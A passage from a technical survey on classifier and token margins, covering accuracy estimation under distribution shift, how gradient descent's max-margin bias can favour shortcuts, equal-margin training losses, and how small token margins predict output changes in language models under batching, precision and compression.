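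The thresholded method still works under other shifts. Garg and colleagues proved this for a simple classifier that combines a reliable feature with a shortcut. When the shortcut agrees with the label, the classifier is always right. When it disagrees, the score for the correct label is spread evenly over a range, say from −0.4 to 0.6, and the classifier is wrong on the 40% of these inputs with negative scores. If the shortcut disagrees for a quarter of the calibration examples, the overall error rate is 10%, and the cut-off is 0.2 because 40% of the examples in that quarter have scores between −0.2 and 0.2.

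If the shortcut disagrees for 62.5% of the new inputs, the error rate and the share of inputs below the cut-off both rise to 25%. The estimate stays exact because the shift changes how many inputs the shortcut disagrees on, but not the distribution of scores among them.

If the scores within the group change, the method can overestimate accuracy. Suppose the clearest examples disappear and the range becomes −0.4 to 0.1. The classifier is now wrong on 80% of the group, but only 60% of the group falls below the cut-off. If a quarter of the inputs are in this group, as in the calibration set, the true error rate is 20% but the method estimates 15%.

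### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate the accuracy of every classifier under every shift. Even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, one can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if an assumption about the shift determines the probability of each label for each new input.

A small example shows why. In the old data, half the patients are ill. A spot appears on the scans of 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The model predicts "ill" when it sees a spot, and it is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, only 36% of scans show a spot, compared with 60% before. At least two explanations fit:

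| | Fewer patients are ill | Fewer scans show a spot, for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | How often ill and healthy patients have spots | How often patients with and without spots are ill |
| Share of scans with a spot | 36% | 36% |
| Share of patients who are ill | 10% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the model | 72% | 83% |

The left column shows a label shift and the right column a covariate shift. The scans, the model's predictions and its margins are identical in both, so any method that estimates accuracy from them must return the same estimate for both. If it returns 83%, it is right in one case and 11 points too high in the other.

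More generally, if two sets of label probabilities fit everything the operator knows, some classifier has a different accuracy under each, and the operator cannot determine from the known data which accuracy is correct. If only one set fits, the operator can use it to calculate the accuracy of any classifier.

An operator who knows the type of shift can estimate the model's new accuracy from the old labelled examples. Under label shift, the operator reweights the examples so that the classes have their new frequencies, then measures accuracy on them. Under covariate shift, the weights reflect how much more or less common each kind of input has become, so every kind must also have occurred in the old data. If the operator can label inputs from the new source, there is no need to assume a type of shift. With 400 randomly chosen inputs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most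 2.5 percentage points under any shift.

### Accuracy on familiar data

A developer choosing between models may not need margins, because accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on both kinds of data. For many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line once the researchers transformed both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the function used in randomised smoothing. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models on the newly collected ImageNet-V2 photographs, and for 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images from later years. Longer training, more data from the same source or a different network design moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

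The line usually lies below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. In a theoretical model with two normally distributed classes, the shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and their spread by γ, which multiplies Φ⁻¹ of a linear classifier's accuracy by about α/γ. If this ratio is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on familiar data falls to about 87.5% on the new data, and one with 99% falls to about 94.8%. The shift may also move the classes in a random direction, but this has little effect when there are many features, because a random direction is then almost always nearly perpendicular to the classifier's weights.

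There are important exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar tissue slides ranged from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. The theory suggested that this was because such noise is equally strong in every direction, while natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images, the figure rose to 93%.

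In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness in networks with many of their weights removed. Accuracy on familiar data accounted for 89% to 97% of the variation in accuracy on brightened images but only 10% to 47% on images with Gaussian noise, depending on how they chose the weights to remove. They tried several other measures, including how sensitive the outputs were to small changes in the input, and none was consistently the best predictor.

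Kalita and Singh compared 13 models trained on CIFAR-10 and found a rank correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted ones. Their consistency score added almost nothing once they accounted for clean accuracy. The correlation is useful for picking the best model, but it does not give any model's accuracy, because the order would stay the same even if all 13 lost half their accuracy.

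High accuracy on familiar classes is also a poor guide to how well a model's scores can be used to detect unknown classes. Across 56 models in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, then became slightly worse at higher accuracies.

### Agreement between models

To turn familiar accuracy into an estimate for new data, a developer needs the slope and height of the line, and measuring them directly takes labels from the new source. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way around this. When the accuracies of neural networks follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other follow nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so the developer can proceed as follows:

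1. Run several networks on familiar inputs and on new ones, and measure how often each pair agrees on each set.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to the agreement rates and fit a line through the pairs.
3. If the pairs lie close to the line, use its slope and height to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate for the new data.

Unlike average confidence, the check in the last step can warn the developer of some failures, but it is not a guarantee. The two explanations for the missing spots imply the same agreement between any set of models, so the impossibility result applies here too. The 2022 study found the pattern across many networks and shifts but did not claim that it is universal.

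Using disagreement directly as the error rate, as in the earlier table, works only if networks disagree about as often as a single network is wrong. If they tend to make the same mistakes, it underestimates the error rate. This is a concern for language models, because *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that they fail together more often than chance would predict. A chance-corrected measure of shared failure was 0.167 for the least diverse fifth of model pairs and 0.086 for the most diverse fifth.

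A cautious operator may prefer a lower limit on accuracy to a best guess. *ODD* (2025) compares lower limits derived from disagreement between models. Limits computed from the models' internal features were on average 17 to 28 percentage points from the true accuracy, depending on the method and the group of models, and were valid for 93% to 100% of the distribution shifts. Limits computed from logits were closer, at 7 to 15 points, but were valid for 73% to 99% of the shifts.

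The share of new inputs whose features lie close to those of the training data is less informative about accuracy. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measured this share for 50 networks tested on radar images. The share had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on only one of the datasets, and that correlation was weak, at 0.30 to 0.36.

### Can familiar data alone forecast failure?

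Sometimes a developer wants a warning before any new inputs exist. Margins on familiar data might show which of several models would perform worse after a change, but they can't show whether a particular change will happen, such as a manufacturer swapping two colours.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, all with a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They froze each network's features, trained a new final layer on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and measured its accuracy. They then compared this accuracy with measurements of the original network on CIFAR-10, including the entropy of its predictions, which is low when the network is confident.

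Chou and colleagues also measured the geometry of the features. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which one class's features vary, with more weight on the examples that matter most for separating classes. The table gives the correlations they found for five network designs.

| Measurement on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | MobileNet | EfficientNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
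| Test accuracy | 0.17 | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.53 | −0.24 |
| Entropy | −0.62 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −0.63 |
| Effective dimension | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

The correlation with entropy even changed sign, so a developer could not know whether high confidence predicted better or worse transfer for a new design. Effective dimension was much more consistent. Networks that represented each class in only a few directions transferred worse, perhaps because they had discarded features needed for the new classes.

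The researchers then applied this finding to 20 ImageNet model designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. Effective dimension and a related measure correctly predicted which set would transfer better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%. The evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests, because the geometric rule selected the older weights in 14 of the 15 designs where it made a prediction. It may largely have detected one difference between two ways of training.

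This kind of transfer also differs from using a finished classifier on shifted inputs because it involves training a new layer with labels. Chou and colleagues found that ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor for corrupted images of the original classes.

Confidence can also mislead a developer choosing between versions of the same model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracks a model's perplexity during training, which is low when the model gives the correct answers a high probability. On familiar data, lower perplexity went with better predictions (correlation −0.94). On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident and its remaining errors raised perplexity more.

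The shape of the score distribution gave somewhat better forecasts in a study of detectors for jamming and other interference with satellite navigation. In *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, Baweja (2026) simulated 13 detectors and measured how far each one's AUROC fell as the interference became subtler. He then used a linear formula to predict the fall from statistics of the detector's scores on familiar data. One of these statistics was a kind of margin, calculated by taking the gap between the lowest scores for interference and the highest scores for normal signals, excluding the most extreme 5% on each side, and dividing it by the overall spread.

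For detectors left out when fitting the formula, R² was 0.47. Part of this arises because the formula uses the familiar AUROC to predict the fall, which is itself defined as the familiar AUROC minus the later one. Without the familiar AUROC, the shape of the scores gave an R² of 0.34 for new detectors and 0.27 for new types of interference. Detectors with a high AUROC but heavily overlapping scores tended to have the largest falls in AUROC.

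The forecasts were much weaker on real recordings. When Baweja tested the formula on the larger of two field datasets, R² was 0.11 for new detectors and −0.25 for new types of attack. The negative value means that the formula did worse than predicting the average fall every time.

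## Does training for larger margins make a model more reliable under shift?

Training for larger margins can protect a model against small changes to its inputs, but it can also make the model depend on a shortcut, so that it fails when the shortcut stops working. Ordinary training already enlarges margins, although they are not part of its objective.

### Why ordinary training enlarges margins

With two classes, the usual training loss (cross-entropy) for an example with training margin m is ln(1 + exp(−m)), which falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, training can still lower the loss by making the weight vector w longer. Doubling w turns a margin of 5 into 10 and lowers that example's loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045. The length of w therefore grows without limit, but only the direction of w affects the decisions.

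Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches that of the hard-margin support vector machine, which has the largest possible minimum margin for its length. The result holds from any starting point if the steps are small enough and some linear classifier fits the training data perfectly. The reasoning is as follows:

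1. **Small margins have more influence.** Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training examples to w, with each example multiplied by its label. An example with a large margin m has a weight of about exp(−m).
2. **The imbalance grows with w.** Suppose two examples have margins of 0.1 and 0.2 when w has length 1. At length 50, their margins are 5 and 10, and the first has about 150 times the influence of the second. At length 100, it has about 22,000 times the influence.
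3. **Only the closest examples matter in the end.** Later steps consist almost entirely of the examples nearest the boundary, and the earlier steps become negligible compared with the length of w. A separating w built only from its closest examples, all equally close, is the maximum-margin solution.

Convergence is very slow. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the error in the direction typically shrinks like 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but only halves the error in the direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as lengthening w while slowly rotating it.

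Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to linear networks of any depth, which stack layers without nonlinear units. They also showed that the result fails for losses that shrink too slowly as margins grow.

Less is known about networks with nonlinear units. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarises results for networks in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Gradient descent on such a network approaches a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but this direction need not have the largest margin. The training algorithm also affects which kind of margin is maximised. In a linear classifier, Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight rather than relative to the length of w.

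*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines the drift towards large margins with bounds like those in the second section to explain why models do well on new data from the same source. But the same drift can be harmful under a shift.

### How a larger margin can favour a shortcut

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a maximum-margin classifier can rely more on a shortcut than on a feature that determines the label. They generated examples with 300 features:

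- The **stable feature** always equals the label, +1 or −1.
- The **shortcut** is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the training data.
- The other 298 features are random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A linear classifier was trained on 1,000 examples and tested on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It got every training example right but was less than 40% accurate on the test data, worse than guessing. The training loss was around one billionth, so incomplete training does not explain the errors. Test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% on the rest. A classifier that used only the stable feature would have made no errors on either group.

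The maximum-margin solution is also the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, which helps explain why training did not find that classifier. The stable feature needs a weight of 1 to produce this margin, but the shortcut needs only 0.1 because its values are ten times larger. The shortcut points to the wrong label on the misled examples, but a classifier can still get these right by memorising their noise.

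Suppose the stable feature contributes 0.3 to the margin and the shortcut contributes 0.7 when it is right.

| Example | Stable feature | Shortcut | Noise, on average | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, shortcut right | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Training, shortcut misleads | 0.3 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New, shortcut right | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| New, shortcut misleads | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.4 |

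The training margins give no sign of the problem. On new misleading cases, the memorised noise is absent and the average margin is −0.4.

When there are many noise features, a classifier can memorise examples with only small changes to its weights. For each misled example, it adds a small multiple of the example's noise, times its label, to the noise weights. With d noise features, this raises that example's margin in proportion to d. The effect on any other example's margin is random and grows only in proportion to √d.

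Suppose there are 2,000 training examples with 1,000 noise features each, and the shortcut is misleading in 10 of them. The squared length of w is about 0.3² for the stable feature, plus 0.07² for the shortcut and 1.4² × 10/1,000 for the noise. The total is about 0.11, so w has a length of about 0.34. Random overlaps between the examples' noise spread the margins around 1.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the smallest of the 2,000 should be near 0.5. A classifier that used only the stable feature, with a w of the same length, would have margins of 0.34. The mixed classifier therefore has the larger minimum margin, but it would get only about 1 in 500 new misleading cases right.

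The general theorem covers large training sets of n examples, k of them misleading, with k at most n/10. Here d is the total number of features and B is the size of the shortcut. Suppose d is at least C₁·k·log(3n) and B is above C₂·√(d/k), for some constants C₁ and C₂. Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier's score than the stable feature does, so accuracy on new misleading cases is at most 50%.

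The classifier in the simulation had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, so its reliance on the shortcut can't be explained by having more weights than examples, which is often blamed for shortcut learning. Puli and colleagues saw the same pattern when they penalised long weight vectors and when they trained neural networks. But their theorem depends on the size of the shortcut's values. If these were much smaller than the stable feature's, using the shortcut would require a longer w.

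### When the maximum margin ignores the shortcut

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, had already found that a shortcut's correlation with the label is not enough to mislead a maximum-margin classifier. If the data contains only a stable feature and a shortcut, with no noise, using the shortcut lowers the margin of every example where it disagrees with the label. Compensating would require a larger weight on the stable feature, and so a longer weight vector w. The maximum-margin solution therefore gives the shortcut no weight, even if it matches the label 99% of the time.

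Real stable features are harder to use than a single number. When Nagarajan and his co-authors fitted maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits, they needed a longer w as the number of training examples grew. They suspect this is because larger datasets include rarer and harder examples. Fitting only the few misled examples then takes a much shorter w than fitting the whole dataset. The classifier can therefore keep w shortest by using the shortcut for the majority and the stable features mainly for the misled examples. As misled examples become very rare, the shortcut's contribution approaches the full margin of 1, and reversing the shortcut turns a margin of 1 into −1.

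One test of this idea added a line to each CIFAR-10 image, with the line's colour correlated with the class. A residual network's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 72.5% when the correlation changed.

Gradient descent can also rely on a shortcut that the maximum-margin solution would ignore, because it approaches that solution slowly. At the start of training, all examples have similar losses, so each weight moves in proportion to how well its feature matches the labels on average. Suppose two features take values of +1 and −1, and the stable one always matches the label while the shortcut matches it 90% of the time. The shortcut's weight then initially grows 0.8 times as fast as the stable feature's. Later steps reduce the shortcut's relative weight, but only at a rate of about 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps.

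To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with a matching shortcut and one with a misleading shortcut. They repeated the matching images until there were ten for every misleading one. Repeating images doesn't change the maximum-margin solution, but it made the networks more dependent on the shortcut. In a case like this, getting closer to the maximum margin would make a linear classifier more reliable.

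### Training for equal margins

Puli and colleagues propose making margins equal instead of as large as possible. In their simulated data, if there are more training examples than features, a linear classifier can have exactly the same positive margin on every example only if it uses the stable feature alone. The average training margins in the table above are equal, but the individual margins vary with the random overlaps in the noise. A classifier with fewer weights than examples can't cancel all this variation.

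Ordinary cross-entropy does not encourage equal margins, since a margin of 10 has a lower loss than a margin of 2. The alternative losses fall until the margin reaches a chosen level and then rise. One of them, the stitched loss, treats a margin m above the threshold u as 2u − m. With a threshold of 2, a margin of 3 therefore has the same loss as a margin of 1. Spectral decoupling, which other researchers introduced earlier for a different reason, adds λ times the squared score to the ordinary loss. With λ = 0.1, the total is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 on every example.

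The researchers tested four such losses on three of the datasets from the earlier work on abstention: the celebrities' hair colour, the birds, with a land or water background as the shortcut, and the online comments, where the task is to spot toxic ones and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut. The researchers chose the training settings using group labels on validation data for the first three columns of results, and using only class labels for the last three.

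| Training method | Birds | Hair | Comments | Birds, class labels only | Hair, class labels only | Comments, class labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8 | 72.8 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 | 75.2 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 | 81.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 67.8 | 61.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 78.7 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
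| Logarithmic penalty | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Damped loss | 78.6 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 75.9 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 66.0 |

Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast are existing remedies that first train an ordinary model to guess which examples the shortcut misleads. All four equal-margin losses beat ordinary training in every column. Their advantage over the existing remedies was clearest without group labels, which is more realistic because developers often don't know the shortcuts. They were also faster, taking about 20 minutes per pass through the celebrity photographs, compared with 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast.

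Each figure is an average of only two runs, and some runs differed widely, so the ranking of the four losses is uncertain. Results for ordinary training on hair colour also varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Puli and colleagues argue that high values of these settings helped by accidentally keeping margins small and similar. Their best ordinary model came from the thirteenth pass through the data, when the loss was about 0.4 for both misled examples and the rest. For a single example, that loss corresponds to a margin of only about 0.7. Their explanation is plausible, but these settings change much else about training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of margins.

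### Why controlling margins may not be enough

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, replied that a bias towards shortcuts can persist when training controls the margins. They proved that, in a linear network, spectral decoupling with a very strong penalty weights features in the same proportions as training on squared error, which can itself favour shortcuts.

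A short calculation shows why the two methods agree. A strong penalty keeps margins close to zero, where the ordinary loss is roughly ln 2 − m/2. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)m² gives, apart from a constant,

(λ/2) · (m − 1/(2λ))².

This is the squared error for a target margin of 1/(2λ), so training tries to bring every margin to the same value.

If the examples in each group vary, it can't succeed completely, and it gives priority to the larger groups. Suppose the groups have centres of length 1 at right angles to each other, and their members vary around these centres with a variance of σ² in each direction. The size of the classifier's weight in the direction of a group that makes up a share π of the data is then

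π / (σ² + π).

With σ² = 1, a group with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.048, a ratio of more than six to one. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The preference for the majority, and so for the shortcut its members share, nearly disappears when the groups are compact.

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different data. In Puli and colleagues' data, the stable feature does not vary within a class, so a classifier can use it to achieve exactly equal margins. In the data that Lim and colleagues analyse, no linear classifier can do this. Photographs are more like the second case, since birds of the same kind differ in shape and pose. The gains in the table suggest that moderate penalties still help on photographs, but equal margins do not guarantee that a model has ignored the shortcut.

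LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a nonlinear network with two layers. The correct label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign or opposite signs, so neither input is informative by itself. A third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. They proved that when the shortcut is almost always right, training proceeds as follows:

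1. The network learns the shortcut first, and its weight on the shortcut grows exponentially.
2. Most examples soon have large margins because the shortcut is right for them. Examples with large margins have little influence on training. At a margin of 5, for instance, an example has about 1/75 of the influence it had at zero.
3. The network therefore learns the correct rule extremely slowly. With enough data to learn this rule if there were no shortcut, it still gets nearly all the majority right and nearly all the misled examples wrong.

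The margins of the two groups are similar in size but opposite in sign, so the network is about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. An operator who looked only at logit margins could not tell the errors from the correct answers.

The proof requires the share of misled examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a weaker correlation, the network eventually learned the correct rule and classified both groups perfectly, though it kept the shortcut in a separate set of units. LaBonte and Muthukumar explain the continued learning by the margin at which the shortcut stops growing. If the shortcut misleads on a share q of the examples, this margin is ln((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 for 10% and 4.6 for 1%. At the smaller margin, the examples retain more influence, so the network can keep learning.

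A network with larger margins can also rely less on a shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a coloured patch as the shortcut. When they swapped the patch colours at test time, the network trained with Adam was 86% accurate, compared with 66.6% for one trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The Adam network generally had larger training margins, but its more complex boundary, which made more use of the digits, probably explains its higher accuracy better than the margins do.

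### Margins depend on direction

A single number for the input margin doesn't show which changes a model is sensitive to. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how far they had to move inputs in particular directions to change a network's decision. They first used artificial data with 100 dimensions, in which one direction determined the class and the rest were noise. The median margin was 2.50 along the useful direction and 12.36 when they allowed any change at right angles to it.

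For images, the researchers separated changes at low frequencies, such as broad shapes and gradual shading, from changes at high frequencies, such as fine texture. Networks trained on ImageNet or handwritten digits had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. When they swapped the high and low frequencies in the training images and trained new networks, the pattern largely reversed. The small margins therefore depended on which features helped classification, not just on the network's design.

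Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had similar margins at all frequencies, so they also used fine detail. A companion paper, *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift* (2020), removed the high frequencies from the images, a change that people can barely see. Networks trained on the original images did badly on the filtered ones, while networks trained on filtered images did equally well on both. One network trained from scratch on filtered images was 89.7% accurate, compared with 93.0% for a network of the same design trained and tested on the originals. Training without the extra detail therefore reduced accuracy on familiar images but protected the network against this particular shift.

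A large margin helps along directions that do not affect the correct label, but a classifier needs some sensitivity along those that do. Moderately larger margins can't protect a model from a reversed shortcut. In the simulation with 300 features, reversing the shortcut moves an input by a distance of 20, while the two classes differ by only 2 along the stable feature. The classifier is safe from this reversal only if it gives the shortcut little or no weight.

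### Where margin training helps

The case for margin training is strongest when the developer knows roughly which changes to expect and those changes are small. Adversarial training and training for a larger certified radius guard against attacks of this kind. Such training may not enlarge margins equally in every direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that margins in an adversarially trained ImageNet network grew most at high frequencies, where they were already much larger than the changes used in training.

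Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FragileFlow*, apply a related idea to language models and image models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Their method does not enlarge every margin. It concentrates on disturbed examples that the model gets wrong or only narrowly right:

1. Disturb the inputs, for example by adding typos or a distracting sentence, and measure how far the correct answer leads its strongest rival.
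2. Set a buffer at the 25th percentile of these leads on separate validation data. Examples with leads below the buffer get a high weight, and those well above it get a low one.
3. For each correct answer, calculate how much weighted probability goes to each wrong answer.
4. Add a penalty that is largest when this probability follows a strong pattern, such as several correct answers losing probability to the same wrong one.
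5. Add another penalty for changes in the model's probabilities when the input and the trainable weights change slightly.

FragileFlow was tested on three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. Adding it to three existing training methods for each model and question set gave 18 comparisons. The main measure was accuracy on disturbed questions for the answer option the model handled worst. It improved in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of 2.7 percentage points over all 18. The largest gain was from 26.7% to 36.1%, for Mistral-7B on science questions. Accuracy on undisturbed questions stayed about the same or rose slightly. Each figure comes from three runs, which often varied by several points, so the overall pattern is more convincing than most of the individual gains.

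On three image datasets, FragileFlow changed a CLIP model's average accuracy on attacked images by less than half a percentage point. Accuracy on the worst class remained at 0% on one dataset, rose from 0% to 0.33% on another and stayed at about 5% on the third. The method reduced the probability the model gave to wrong answers in all these tests, but rarely by enough to change a decision.

The theory behind FragileFlow assumes that the developer specifies the kinds of disturbance in advance, and the tests on language models used only typos, distracting text and format changes. These changes preserve the question's meaning and do not reverse a correlation the model has learned, so the gains are not evidence that the method protects a model when a shortcut it relies on stops working.

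## Do token margins predict when a language model's output will change?

When a small numerical disturbance changes a language model's output, the change usually begins at a token where the two leading candidates were almost tied, so token margins predict such changes well. Margins also help predict which answers will change when someone rewords a question, but the link is weaker and there is less evidence for it.

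### How the same prompt can give different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time. In greedy decoding, it always adds the token with the largest logit. The token margin is the logit margin at one step.

Greedy decoding involves no random choices, so the same prompt should always produce the same output. In practice, three things can disturb the logits without any change to the prompt:

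- **Batching.** A server often processes several users' prompts together, and the number of prompts can change the order in which it adds numbers. Order matters because computers round after each step. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101.
- **Numerical precision.** Two common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, round differently. BF16 keeps three fewer binary digits, so its rounding steps are eight times as coarse.
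- **Compression.** Developers shrink models by storing weights with fewer bits (quantization) or by removing some of them (pruning). This usually disturbs the logits much more than batching does.

### Estimating the flip rate

The flip inequality from the section on guarantees limits what a disturbance of a given size can do to one decision. To estimate how many decisions will flip, we also need to know how common small margins are. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives an approximation for small random disturbances. It assumes that each logit changes independently by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

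1. **The margin moves.** Its change is the difference between two independent disturbances, so it has a standard deviation of √2·σ.
2. **Small margins flip more often.** A step with margin g flips if its margin falls by more than g, which has probability Φ(−g/(√2·σ)). With σ = 0.05, this is 50% for a tie, 24% for a margin of 0.05 and 0.2% for a margin of 0.2.
3. **Only near-ties matter.** Let ρ(g) be the density of steps at margin g, meaning the share of steps per unit of margin. The overall flip rate is the integral of ρ(g)·Φ(−g/(√2·σ)) over all margins. Since only margins of a few σ contribute, we can replace ρ(g) with its value at zero, ρ(0).
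4. **Integrate.** Substituting u = g/(√2·σ) gives ρ(0)·√2·σ times the integral of Φ(−u) from zero to infinity, which is 1/√(2π).

The result is

flip rate ≈ ρ(0)·σ/√π.

With ρ(0) = 0.2, about 1% of steps have a margin below 0.05. If σ = 0.05, the flip rate is 0.2 × 0.05/1.77, or about 0.6%. Doubling either ρ(0) or σ doubles the rate. Flips in which a third token overtakes the top two are negligible when σ is small, because they require a near-tie among three tokens.

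Felicio tested the reasoning on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. At every position, each copy had the same preceding text as the original model, so one flip could not cause another. In the main comparison, Felicio predicted the flip rate from the measured average movement of the margin instead of an assumed value of σ. The observed flip rate was typically between 0.93 and 1.09 times the prediction, depending on the kind of text. Compression lowered small margins about as often as it raised them, as the derivation assumes.

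The approximation fails under extreme compression. At 2 bits per weight, 94% to 100% of decisions flipped. Even under milder compression, the model switched to a third token instead of the runner-up in roughly one flip in eight.

### Batching and precision

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same texts both one at a time and in batches of 32. The output changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). All 62 had margins below 0.05, though only 4.3% of all steps had margins that small. When they ran the texts one at a time again, nothing changed, so batching caused the changes.

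The formula would have overestimated this rate at 0.36%. The share of small margins implies a ρ(0) of about 0.86, and the measured disturbance to the margin corresponds to a σ of about 0.0075. Rounding hid the disturbance completely at about half of the steps, so it was not normally distributed. Margins can therefore identify the vulnerable steps even when the formula gives the wrong number of flips.

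In a comparison of number formats, batching caused 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in a 32-bit format. In BF16, batching changed more than half of the margins on 256-token texts but none on 512-token texts, because at the longer length the software happened to add numbers in the same order with or without batching. A developer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that batching was harmless.

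Batching also affects models that choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed significantly, while those near 0 or 1 changed much less. Softmax helps explain this pattern. If one logit rises by a small amount δ, its token's probability p rises by about p(1 − p)·δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01δ at p = 0.99.

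*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared complete outputs in BF16 and FP16. Across the models and tasks tested, 49% to 100% of prompts gave different outputs. In a detailed examination of 100 school maths problems using TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 outputs differed. At the first differing token, the median margin was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero because BF16 had rounded the two leading logits to the same number. At comparable steps in the outputs that agreed, the median margin was 5.9. Rounding errors in the earlier layers were about as large in both groups, so the margin distinguished the groups better than the size of the error did.

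Du and colleagues then recomputed the final layer in 32-bit precision whenever the margin was below 0.001, which happened in at most 1.4% of steps. The share of identical outputs rose from 41% to 63%, and running time increased by less than 4%. Recomputing every step took about 2.5 times as long and raised the share to only 60%, probably because it also changed logits at steps that had already agreed. Selective recomputation stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more.

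### Compressed diffusion language models

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs Under Parallel Decoding* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested margins on two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. These models start with a blank answer and fill in its positions in a flexible order, often several at once. Xu and colleagues compressed each model to 4 bits and ran it on 400 school maths problems. At every step, they gave the same partly finished answer to an uncompressed copy to see what it would have written there.

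Lower margins in the uncompressed model predicted which tokens would flip under compression, with an AUROC of 0.987 for LLaDA and 0.939 for Dream. Among tokens with margins below 0.1, 47% flipped for LLaDA and 51% for Dream, close to the 50% that the derivation gives for a tie. A normal curve with one fitted scale matched the flip rates across all margins to within 0.1 percentage points on average for LLaDA and 0.8 for Dream.

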